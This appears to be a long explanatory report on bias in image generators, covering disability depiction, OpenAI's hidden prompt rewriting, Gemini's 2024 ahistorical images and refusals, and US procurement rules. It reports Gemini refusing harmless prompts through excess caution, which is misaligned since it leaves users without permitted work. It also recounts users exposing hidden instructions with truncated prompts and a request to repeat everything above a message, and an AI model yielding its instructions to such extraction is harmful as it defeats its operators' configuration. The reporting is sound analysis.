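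Even judging whether such pictures are negative is difficult. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares how SDXL and DALL·E 3 depict mental disorders. Automatic analysis rated SDXL's pictures as more negative, but human raters found DALL·E 3's more negative. DALL·E 3 drew richer scenes, and Tian and colleagues note that such detail can add emotional depth but also reinforce stereotypes. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about INCLUDE-BENCH's warmth and competence scores, which no human raters have checked.

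### Two fixes for "a deaf teacher at work"

A generator could get this prompt wrong by covering the teacher's ears, as DALL·E 3 tended to do, or by drawing a teacher with no sign of deafness. In INCLUDE-BENCH, many pictures for "deaf" fell into the same clusters as pictures of people with no disability. None of the studies used this exact prompt, but they tested similar ones.

The quickest fix is to add the right kind of detail to the prompt. OpenAI's prompt for the deaf artist specified a studio and described his paintings, but ear coverings were still common in pictures of this kind. A better prompt might be "a teacher signing to her class, with a small hearing aid behind one ear". It describes what should be visible and leaves out the word "deaf", which DALL·E 3 associated with the coverings.

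Ten people who wrote their own prompts for Mack, Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. One participant, who wanted someone with one arm, got people with casts and slings until the prompt included a prosthetic instead. But another asked for a blind woman pouring milk with a finger inside the glass to feel when it was full, a technique the participant had learned about from a blind client. After five pictures without the finger, she began to doubt that the technique existed. DALL·E 3 also drew hearing aids badly, so the teacher's might look wrong even if the user asks for one. This fix also only works for users who know what to ask for.

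*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* suggests negative prompting, or naming what to leave out. At each step, a diffusion model with guidance compares a prediction based on the prompt with one based on an empty prompt. Replacing the empty prompt with "wheelchair" steers the picture away from wheelchairs. For the teacher, using "headphones" as the negative prompt might remove the ear coverings, but it wouldn't add a hearing aid or show her signing.

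A slower fix is to train the model on pictures that disabled people have chosen. Over three months, Thieme and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or people with vision impairments. Each organisation agreed to compile 400 images showing how its community wants to appear. The researchers chose these two communities because an internal review of pictures from 662 prompts had found especially high error rates in how they were depicted.

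The libraries have not yet changed what any generator draws. Thieme and colleagues describe them as a foundation for better measures and for future changes to models. The closest result so far is the community scorers described earlier, which only rate pictures. The approach is plausible because fine-tuning on real photographs made SDXL's faces more varied, but that test didn't involve disability.

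A community would also need to define the library for the teacher. Thieme and colleagues worked with separate organisations partly because blind people in Kenya and the United States may use different equipment and want to show the world different things. Deaf people who sign and people who rely on hearing aids might also choose very different pictures of a teacher. For now, a user who needs this picture has more reason to rely on detailed prompts, but training the generator could eventually help users who don't know what details to add.

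### When the prompt doesn't mention disability

Image generators seem to rarely draw visibly disabled people unless asked. *disability and dalle*, a blog post about an early version of DALL·E, reports no visibly disabled people in the results of more than 800 prompts. Not all the prompts asked for people, but if the results included 400 people, a generator that made just 1% of people visibly disabled would have had about a 2% chance of producing none. The post also reports that the prompt "a disabled person" produced a wheelchair in all 12 pictures.

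The World Health Organization estimates that 16% of people worldwide are disabled. Pictures of "a teacher" that matched population shares would show a disability less often than that, because many disabled teachers would look like their colleagues. If a quarter of disabled people had a disability visible in a photo (an invented figure), the matching rate would be 4%, and a user who generated four pictures would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one visibly disabled teacher. The real share of disabilities that are visible is hard to find because surveys usually ask what people have difficulty doing, not whether their disability would show in a photo.

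If generators showed disabled and non-disabled people equally often, half of all teachers in their images would be visibly disabled, which few people would want. Context gives little guidance, since a classroom doesn't imply that the teacher is or isn't disabled. Matching population shares therefore seems the most sensible standard, even with only a rough estimate of the rate.

One objection is that a white cane can change what a picture seems to be about. Readers who see a picture of a blind teacher above an article on maths exams may expect the article to discuss blindness, partly because they seldom see disabled people in pictures about other things. In a 2024 survey cited by Lichtenberg and colleagues, only 2% of disabled respondents felt represented in the media. At a rate of 4%, most users would rarely get a picture of a disabled person, and those who didn't want it could generate another.

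If a deployer reached that rate by adding only the word "disabled" to one prompt in 25, the INCLUDE-BENCH results suggest that about three quarters of the added people would resemble the benchmark's wheelchair pictures, and many of them would be old. A rewriter that specified a hearing aid, a prosthetic hand or a white cane would produce a wider range of people, if the image model could draw these things correctly.

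## OpenAI's rewriting of prompts in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

In July 2022, three months after OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a limited number of outside users, its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make the generator's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

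Without a baseline, that figure is hard to interpret. The share of users who said so must have started at about 8% or less, since it can't have passed 100%, which suggests that the old pictures were very uniform. But it could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and OpenAI published no count of the people in the pictures. It also gave no details of the technique, except that it worked at "the system level".

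### How users found the added words

A prompt that stops mid-sentence can expose words that a system adds to the end, because the image model may treat them as the rest of the sentence. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes a test of this kind that Andy Baio posted on Twitter on the day of the announcement. Baio gave DALL·E 2 the prompt "a sign that spells" and got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian".

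New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes similar results from other users. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and received a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A prompt for a stick figure in front of a text sign produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". Berkeley researcher Jamie Simon said generated pictures rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt included it.

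People shared the most striking pictures, so these tests couldn't show how often DALL·E 2 added words. But an OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

This is a version of population shares that uses everyone on Earth as the population, rather than everyone who does the job. About half of the world's people are women, so about half of the firefighters should be women, which is far above their share of real fire crews.

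### "A portrait of a veterinarian" in DALL·E 3

OpenAI designed DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, to work with GPT-4, which talks to the user and writes the image model's prompts. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were "primarily white, young, and female", according to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card, so the company told GPT-4 to describe more varied people. A later OpenAI test produced mostly pictures of men, but it used a fixed set of prompts, while the trial pictures came from users' own requests.

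In the card's main example, a user types "A portrait of a veterinarian" into ChatGPT. OpenAI calls this prompt "ungrounded" because it names a job but no gender or ethnicity. GPT-4 reads the prompt along with its standing instructions and writes several fuller descriptions that supply the missing details. One might ask for a South Asian woman examining a spaniel, and another for a Black man in a stable (both examples are invented). DALL·E 3 then draws a picture from each description, so it doesn't have to choose the vet's gender or ethnicity itself.

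GPT-4 was already writing more detailed scene descriptions before OpenAI changed its instructions. The DALL·E 3 system card shows one row of images of veterinarians from before the change and one from after, but gives no counts.

The card doesn't include the instructions either. In a February 2024 post on an Oxford University AI ethics site, Conitzer and Leben published a version that Leben had obtained two months earlier by asking ChatGPT to repeat everything above his message. It told ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of each person, to give every descent "EQUAL probability", and to avoid the words "various" and "diverse". The last rule makes sense because "diverse" would leave the choice to the image model.

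The instructions gave GPT-4 "some examples" of descents: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. If GPT-4 had chosen equally from only this list, a third of the people would have been white, because both "Caucasian" and "White" appear, and none would have been East Asian. But GPT-4 was free to add other descents.

A chatbot can misquote its own instructions, but a developer's complaint supports this version. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the developer's January 2024 forum post about a prompt for a girl named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, which are five of the six descents on Leben's list.

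If the wording is right, OpenAI had moved from the world's population shares to equal shares in less than 18 months. Conitzer and Leben use American doctors to show how much such a choice matters. About 6% are Black, compared with 14% of the US population. If each of the five racial groups in the census were equally likely to appear, 20% of the doctors pictured would be Black.

Conitzer found in January 2024 that OpenAI had already removed the rule, but neither researcher could establish why. Its removal may help explain why 90% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew in OpenAI's 2025 comparison were white, though the instructions used in that test aren't public.

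### What the card's scores measure

OpenAI tried to bring GPT-4's prompts closer to what it wanted by tuning the instructions or by adding a second rewriting step, in which a language model revised the prompt before DALL·E 3 received it. For that step, OpenAI tested GPT-4 and a version of the smaller GPT-3.5 with extra training.

| Second rewriting step | Score with the old instructions | Score with the tuned instructions |
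|---|---|---|
| No second step | 60.8 | 64.0 (the version OpenAI deployed) |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Rewriting by the specially trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions added only 3.2 points, while a second step added more than ten, even with the old instructions. OpenAI initially deployed the tuned instructions without a second step, which scored 64.0, citing latency, performance and user experience. That gave it about a fifth of the 16.3-point improvement its best configuration offered. A second step makes every user wait for another model, but the card gives no timings, so outsiders can't judge whether the improvement would have justified the delay.

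The score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent what OpenAI calls its "idealized behavior". The card's description of its bias evaluations suggests that these tasks test whether the rewriter adds gender and race to the prompts that need them, and how evenly it distributes them. The score therefore seems to measure the wording of prompts. A score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of the pictures were diverse, and OpenAI warns that the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

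A prompt could score well and still lead to a bad picture, because DALL·E 3 might ignore the description or draw the South Asian vet as a caricature. The card also doesn't give the number of test prompts, so the 3.2-point difference could be due to chance.

### Failures that OpenAI reported

The rewriter sometimes added people when the user hadn't asked for any. One rewritten prompt for a scene about tiny potato kings placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. OpenAI calls this "over-grounding" and says it was a particular problem in early versions.

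A single word added to a prompt could change more than the person it described. In one of the card's examples, an elderly man reads a newspaper in a park. Adding "Japanese" changed both his ethnicity and the blurred background. Nationality labels had the same effect on houses and streets in other generators, but here the rewriter may have added the label. Users could therefore get a different park from the one they wanted because of a word they hadn't typed.

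An ethnicity given for one person could also affect how another was depicted. OpenAI tested a prompt in which a woman plays the violin beside a man with a guitar, and specified an ethnicity only for the man. The violinist also looked Asian when the man was described as "Asian", but her appearance didn't match his when he was described as "African". The card doesn't explain why. DALL·E 3 may already have associated the violin with Asian players, in which case a slight influence from the word "Asian" would have been enough. Swapping the instruments would be a simple way to check. Describing every person separately, as Leben's version of the instructions required, should reduce this problem.

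The rewriter also missed some prompts that it should have changed. For example, it could fail to add diversity to a request for two bank employees holding signs that read "we the people".

### The argument over hidden rewriting

Eryk Salvaggio calls the practice "shadow prompting", after shadow banning, in which a platform lets people post but hides their posts from others. In *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, Salvaggio (2023) accepts that rewriting can be helpful, for instance when it turns a short request into a livelier picture, but objects to the secrecy. If a rewriter covers up a model's biases, users and independent researchers can't find them or question the company's choice of remedy. The history of DALL·E 2 supports this complaint, since the public learned how the technique worked only after users tricked the system into revealing it.

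Other critics object that rewriting overrides the user. Popular AI cites a forum user who was making a storyboard with DALL·E 2 in July 2022 and found that the characters' ethnicity changed from one picture to the next. It also reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task by 58%. The experiment wasn't about diversity, and any added detail does harm when the task is to copy a picture. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how rewriting affects someone who only wants a nice picture of a vet.

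A third complaint is that rewriting prompts leaves the image model unchanged. Offert and Phan write that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user", and argue that the added words conceal the dominance of whiteness in the model instead of confronting it. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told New Scientist that the technique was a "sticking plaster". Salvaggio adds that replacing a white man in a lab coat with a Black woman in a lab coat only exchanges one stereotyped doctor for another. This complaint is slightly overstated for DALL·E 3, because OpenAI had also loosened some filters on its training data, partly to include more pictures of women.

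The best reply to these critics is that an image has to include details the prompt leaves out. The developer who wrote about Kate and her friends asked whether the children's ethnicity could stay unspecified. The prompt can omit it, but if the rewriter doesn't specify it, the children's appearance will depend on the image model's defaults, and DALL·E 3's were mostly white. OpenAI is responsible for those defaults too, since it selected the training data and released the model.

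A rewriter can be biased even without a diversity instruction. Park and colleagues decoded the text representations that some newer generators made from neutral job titles, and often found gendered words that the user hadn't written. These words matched the people in the pictures 64% of the time. Urman and colleagues found that rewritten prompts that named no country were most similar to those that named the United States, so a rewriter seems to give such prompts a setting closer to the United States than to anywhere else.

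This reply works well for "a portrait of a veterinarian", where the user has expressed no preference. It doesn't justify the Filipino man among the potatoes, or a storyboard character who changes ethnicity between panels. It also fails when the context determines who should appear. In Wan and colleagues' tests on historical events, diversity instructions made the racial mix more varied in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about a third of all cases.

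The reply also doesn't justify the secrecy. A rewritten prompt is ordinary text that a company can easily show to the user, whereas people can find out an image model's default only by generating many pictures. Conitzer and Leben see this as an advantage of written instructions, which the public can read and criticise. Someone who generates two or three pictures of vets won't notice a skew that shows up only across hundreds. This is a problem for the view, which Conitzer and Leben also mention, that companies should leave such instructions out so that everyone can see how biased the data is.

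Critics are right that rewriting prompts leaves the model itself unchanged. This matters most because the remedy may not last. OpenAI could drop its diversity rule as easily as it had added it, and most users would have had no way to tell.

### What companies disclose now

OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 in May 2026, but still rewrites prompts for their successors. *Image generation*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, says that the chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and that developers can read the new version in the "revised_prompt" field. The guide mentions no way to switch this off. Its example prompt is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The wording leaves some doubt about which animal has the scarf. The revised version gives it to the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly".

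Developers can also call the image model directly, without a chat model. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference for doing this, says that GPT image models don't return the revised prompt. A developer can't tell from the lack of a revised prompt alone whether the system rewrote the original.

Google offered more control over its Imagen models. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter was on by default, but developers could disable it, though this might reduce picture quality. Google returned the rewritten text only when the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. But Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* says all Imagen models will shut down, as early as August 17, 2026. For the Gemini 3 image models that replace them, Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes a "thinking" process that developers can inspect but can't disable.

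Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service until March 2026. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives the goal of rewriting prompts as "more diverse and higher-quality images".

| Service | Can developers read the new text? | Can they switch the step off? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on Azure (retired) | Yes | No |
| Imagen 3 and 4 (being retired) | If the prompt is under 30 words | Yes |
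| GPT image models, through a chat model | Yes | No switch documented |
| GPT image models, called directly | No | No switch documented |
| Gemini 3 image models | They can read the model's "thoughts" | No |

All of this is for developers, and users of the ordinary web versions normally don't see the rewritten prompt. The "Help me write" button in Google's developer console for Imagen would suit them better. It showed the enhanced prompt before generating an image and let the user edit it. Someone who saw "a South Asian woman" added to a request for a vet could keep, change or delete the words.

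One rewritten prompt still doesn't reveal the rule behind it. A developer who reads "a South Asian woman" can't tell whether the rewriter uses that description every time or one time in six. Unless OpenAI published its instructions, the developer would have to send the same request many times and count how often each description appeared.

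## Google's Gemini in 2024 and the US rules that followed

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini, its chat assistant. Within three weeks, users discovered that it drew the US Founding Fathers as people of colour, and Google stopped it from drawing people. In July 2025, President Donald Trump cited such pictures in an executive order about which AI models federal agencies may buy.

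### Launch, complaints and pause

Most of the complaints came within two days. As Morris reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024), users began posting the pictures on Wednesday, February 21. Besides the Founding Fathers, Gemini had drawn popes and colonial figures as people of colour. One user found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate, and another made a game of trying to get a picture of a "Caucasian male" and reported no success. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist". Pictures for "a 1943 German soldier" also spread widely because they showed a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi army uniforms. On Thursday morning, Google announced that it was pausing images of people.

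The next day, Google explained in a blog post by a senior vice president, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), that two things had failed. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, but didn't list the prompts Gemini had refused.

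These failures need different remedies. Turning off the added variety would have corrected the pictures of popes, but Gemini might still have refused to draw a white veterinarian. Making it less cautious would not have changed those pictures of popes. A user can't always tell which failure occurred. The person who wanted a Caucasian male may have received refusals, pictures of other people, or both.

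Google confirmed that it had tuned Gemini for variety but did not say how. Wan and colleagues, whose study of historical pictures began from this incident, attribute such errors to diversity instructions in the prompt, like those OpenAI used for DALL·E 3. That is plausible, but extra training of the image model could have produced the same pictures, and Raghavan mentions only "tuning". Musk's charge of racism implies that Google meant to exclude white people. Raghavan denied wanting Gemini to refuse to depict any group. The pictures can't show what Google intended, because a careless rule could produce the same results as a deliberate one.

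The pause lasted about six months. On August 28, 2024, Google announced that images of people would return over the following days with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers using Gemini in English. Gemini still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. In Google's own tests, Imagen 3 drew more varied people than Imagen 2, the model behind the February pictures. By early 2026, however, Balestri's software classified as white nearly everyone a later Gemini model drew for neutral prompts.

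### The dispute over Google's aim

The case against Google is that a user who asks for the Founding Fathers has named real people whose portraits survive, so Gemini had no race or gender to choose. The reported errors also ran in one direction, which random mistakes wouldn't do. Google could have found them before the launch by testing a simple prompt such as "a pope".

Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, admitted the errors but defended the aim. In a post that Morris quotes, he wrote that Google designs its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. Raghavan similarly argued that people who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. DALL·E 3's mostly white defaults suggest that they might see only one without some adjustment.

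Krawczyk's standard is based on population shares among Google's users, while OpenAI had used the whole world's population for DALL·E 2. The two standards would produce different pictures because Google has many users in some countries and few in others. Outsiders would need figures on those users to check whether Gemini met the target. It is also unclear why footballers in a picture should resemble the people who use a chat assistant.

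Both sides agreed about the images of popes, since Krawczyk accepted that historical scenes need more care. They still disagreed about prompts that don't specify who the person is, such as one for someone walking a dog. A critic can argue that Google should leave such prompts unchanged, but the image model's defaults would then determine what the person looks like.

### Why one rule can't cover a teacher and a German soldier

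A rule that adds variety whenever a prompt names no race or gender treats "a teacher" and "a German soldier in 1943" alike. This doesn't harm accuracy for teachers, who include men and women of every ethnicity, but almost all German soldiers in 1943 were white men, so almost every added label is a mistake. If the rule chose the race in each picture from seven groups with equal chances, all four pictures in a set of soldiers would show white people only about once in 2,400 sets.

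To tell the prompts apart, a system has to recognise that "a German soldier in 1943" refers to a real group at a particular time. The date matters because a German soldier today could easily be a woman or have Turkish parents. The system also has to know who belonged to that group and in roughly what proportions, since a simple list of who was present wouldn't show which members were rare. In 1943 the German army included a legion of a few thousand Indian volunteers, most of them recruited from prisoners of war, alongside millions of other soldiers. An Indian man in German uniform would be right for a prompt about that legion but misleading as one of four pictures of a typical German soldier.

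The system also has to work out whether the user wants a historically accurate image. A theatre director with a racially mixed cast might ask for "a Black actor as George Washington". Raghavan wanted Gemini to follow identity labels and to respect historical contexts, but those aims conflict here. Following the label seems right, since the user chose it and isn't asking what Washington looked like.

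Even accurate images of the soldiers should vary, because the real soldiers differed in age, face and build. A generator that corrected false diversity by drawing the same blond man four times would still be inaccurate.

### How DoFaiR measures historical accuracy

To build their test set, DoFaiR, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list famous events from different periods and cultures, with three kinds of participant for each. A program searched Wikipedia for passages about who took part, and GPT-4o used them to label the largest racial or gender group and all the groups present. The final set has 600 cases about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

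For each case, an image model had to draw the faces of representative participants. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups, and the main score counts how many of those groups the picture gets right:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

Suppose a picture of the Founding Fathers shows white, Black and East Asian men. Of the seven groups, it correctly shows one and correctly leaves out four, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. A picture that would have caused outrage in February 2024 can therefore get a fairly high score, and a drop of a few points can mean many wrong faces.

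A second score compares the number of racial groups in the picture with the number in the historical record. The picture of the Founding Fathers shows two more groups than the record does. The table gives DALL·E 3's averages, with the second score converted into groups per picture.

| Prompt given to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Event and participants only | 64.9% | 1.3 |
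| With "from diverse gender / racial groups" added | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Same, after step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| Same, with facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| Same, with facts looked up in Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction raised the number of wrong groups only from about 2.5 to 3.0 out of seven. The researchers used DALL·E 3's default settings, so OpenAI's rewriting step may have caused some of the original errors. But it is probably not the main cause, because Stable Diffusion 2, which has no such step, started from a similar 63.7%. The face classifier may also have caused some errors, since misreading one face in a crowd is enough to add a group that isn't there.

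To address this problem, Wan and colleagues establish the facts before generating the image. A language model either identifies who took part in the event from its training or summarises Wikipedia's coverage of it, and the result goes into the prompt along with the diversity instruction. When the method used Wikipedia, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than it had been without any diversity instruction.

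Simple step-by-step reasoning almost restored the original accuracy on race but helped much less with gender. Another diversity instruction lowered gender accuracy from 78.4% to 69.7%. Reasoning raised it only to 71.8%, while using Wikipedia raised it to 79.3%. (For the instruction in the table, DALL·E 3's gender scores are identical to Stable Diffusion's, which may be a copying error.) Besides historical knowledge, a system needs a rule that historical accuracy comes first. In one example, the language model inferred that only men had taken part but still produced a plan to change that, because the prompt asked for diversity.

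The test favors the Wikipedia method because Wikipedia also supplied the correct answers. Even so, the method left about two of the seven groups wrong in the average picture. It might do worse on an obscure battle, or on an event about which historians and Wikipedia disagree.

Looking up facts also takes time, and OpenAI had rejected a second rewriting step for DALL·E 3 partly because of the delay it would add. That objection is weaker now that the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws, though this doesn't mean it looks up who was present at an event. DoFaiR can't show how well any remedy would have worked for Gemini, because Google had switched off Gemini's images of people during the tests.

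### OpenAI's test for ahistorical images

OpenAI's March 2025 system card for 4o image generation includes a test for ahistorical images, on which DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o scored 97%. If these scores are the share of pictures without such an error, a user who asks for four pictures has about an 11% chance of getting at least one ahistorical picture from 4o, and about a 28% chance from DALL·E 3. These scores aren't comparable with DoFaiR's, which look much worse, because DoFaiR uses prompts for groups of people and marks seven racial categories in every picture, giving a generator many more chances to be wrong.

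OpenAI's 2026 cards don't update the result. Other companies' generators also had the problem in 2025, including Adobe's Firefly in Friedrich and colleagues' test.

### The executive order of July 2025

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. Its opening section complains of a major model that drew Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope with the wrong race or sex. It names no company, but the description fits Gemini. It also mentions a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made similar images for other races.

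The order attributes the historical errors to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Google had admitted to tuning for variety, but described the historical pictures as an oversight. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which would cover Google's tuning for variety in pictures of dog walkers as well as its inaccurate pictures of popes.

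Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

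The order binds the heads of federal agencies, including the military departments. It places no duty on companies that sell only to the public, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. Contracts require companies that sell to the government to follow the principles. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

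### The budget office's guidance

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and buy, had to explain how to apply the principles, and its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It required agencies to update their buying policies by March 11, 2026, and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

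The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance mainly requires vendors to disclose information and doesn't ban any particular model. Every vendor of a language model must supply its rules for acceptable use, instructions for users, a way to report outputs that break the principles, and a model, system or data card. For some uses, an agency may also ask for the system prompt, the categories the filters block and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. If the variety in Gemini's images came from a hidden instruction, a request like this would reveal it to the agency, but not to the public.

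The requirements don't apply to national security systems or to language models under free, open-source licences. Vought still encourages agencies to follow the principles for national security systems and to check the open-source models before use. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this lets off the largest vendors, which already had contracts. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, signed an 18-month contract for its model Grok in September 2025. Hickok also criticises the reliance on vendors' own tests. Vendors choose what to measure, and complaints about biased output usually go to them rather than to the government.

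### What agencies and vendors had done by late 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in May 2026, tells contracting officers to put the principles into new contracts and to treat compliance as a condition of payment. It also calls for independent testing, such as comparing a model's responses to paired prompts. A tester could test an image generator this way by asking for pictures celebrating the achievements of two different groups. The rules do not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories and other sites.

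The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, took longer to settle its terms. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, told the GSA that its draft terms were too vague to carry out, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The alliance argued that language models give probabilistic answers and can't guarantee perfect accuracy, and it asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

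The final version moved towards that request. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias. The government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor can't be charged more than 25% of the order for removing the model. These terms took effect on October 19, 2026.

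The Pentagon issued a memo a day later. Under the memo, compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the military can adapt the contract language to the purchase and its risks (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

By late 2026, the main visible effects were new contract terms and paperwork. None of these documents sets a target for who should appear in a picture of a teacher, or a pass mark for historical images.

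### Whether the rules reach image generators

The order's binding rule covers only language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". That definition excludes models that only make pictures, even though the order begins by discussing pictures. The order left the budget office to specify when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

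Agencies that buy tools for generating images or voices must use Vought's guidance "where practicable" to decide what documentation to ask for. The guidance does not require every image generator to meet the principles, though an agency can write them into a contract.

The later rules cover different kinds of systems. The Energy Department's contract clause covers AI systems as well as language models, and its definition of generative AI includes image tools. But the principles apply to a model other than a language model only if the department decides they should. An early version of the GSA's terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The final terms are narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), they apply when a language model is a material feature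 of the product and government data passes through it.

| Rule | A separate image generator | An image generator inside a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Left to the budget office | Covers the language model |
| Budget office guidance | Documentation, where practicable | Covers the language model |
| Energy Department letter | If the department decides so | Covers the language model |
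| Final GSA terms | Probably not covered | Covered if it handles government data |

The right-hand column matters more in practice, because chat assistants now make many of the pictures. If the assistant's language model rewrites prompts, an instruction to vary people's ethnicity would be part of its system prompt, which an agency can ask to see. It is less clear whether the picture itself counts as a "response" under the principles. A vendor could argue that a picture isn't natural language, but an agency could reply that it bought one product and that the picture was made from a written description.

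### The arguments over the order

Supporters see the order as a buyer setting standards for what it buys. The White House argues that the government has an obligation not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda, whatever private customers choose. The Gemini pictures are good evidence for this view. A museum or school that relied on them would have misinformed people, and users could not see the choice Google had made for them. The neutrality principle also allows a developer's judgments if users can readily see them, which addresses the secrecy that critics of prompt rewriting had complained about since DALL·E 2.

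Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's policy, which treated discrimination by AI systems as the danger and called for safeguards against it. Opponents also worry about who decides what counts as ideological. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing models for bias but says "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the GSA's final terms much less harmful than the drafts, but thinks an official could still use them to pressure a vendor.

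Hickok offers evidence that enforcement may depend on the vendor. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation told the budget office that Grok had produced Holocaust-denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. As of March 2026, the administration was expanding Grok's use. If the test is historical accuracy, such answers are at least as serious a failure as an image of a Black Founding Father.

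The truth-seeking principle works well for pictures that can be checked against history. An agency could test a generator on popes and German soldiers, much as Wan and colleagues did, without having to define ideology. The principle offers little help with a prompt like "a teacher", since no single picture of a teacher is the true one.

Removing all adjustments for diversity might not protect a vendor, because a model's defaults can also be inaccurate. GPT Image 2's pictures of people working alone on software, for example, showed men far more often than their share of US computer science students would suggest. The neutrality principle would allow a vendor to leave such defaults alone, because it forbids only judgments that developers build in intentionally. But an agency could object to the gap under the truth-seeking principle, which requires accuracy whether or not anyone intended the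 error.

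## Refusals that fall on identity words

Six weeks after Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, The Verge published *Meta's AI image generator can't imagine an Asian man with a white woman* (Sato, 2024). Sato tried dozens of times on Instagram and got only one picture of an East Asian person with a white person. When Sato repeated that prompt, both people were Asian again. Changing "white" to "Caucasian" or asking for friends instead of a couple made no difference. The next day, *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* (Thorbecke, 2024) reported similar results from CNN's tests.

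| Request | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asian man and white wife | Both | Two Asian people |
| Asian woman with Black friend | Sato | Two Asian women |
| Asian woman with African American friend | Sato | Accurate |
| South Asian man with Caucasian wife | Sato | Accurate once, then two South Asian people |
| Black woman with white husband | Thorbecke | Black couples |
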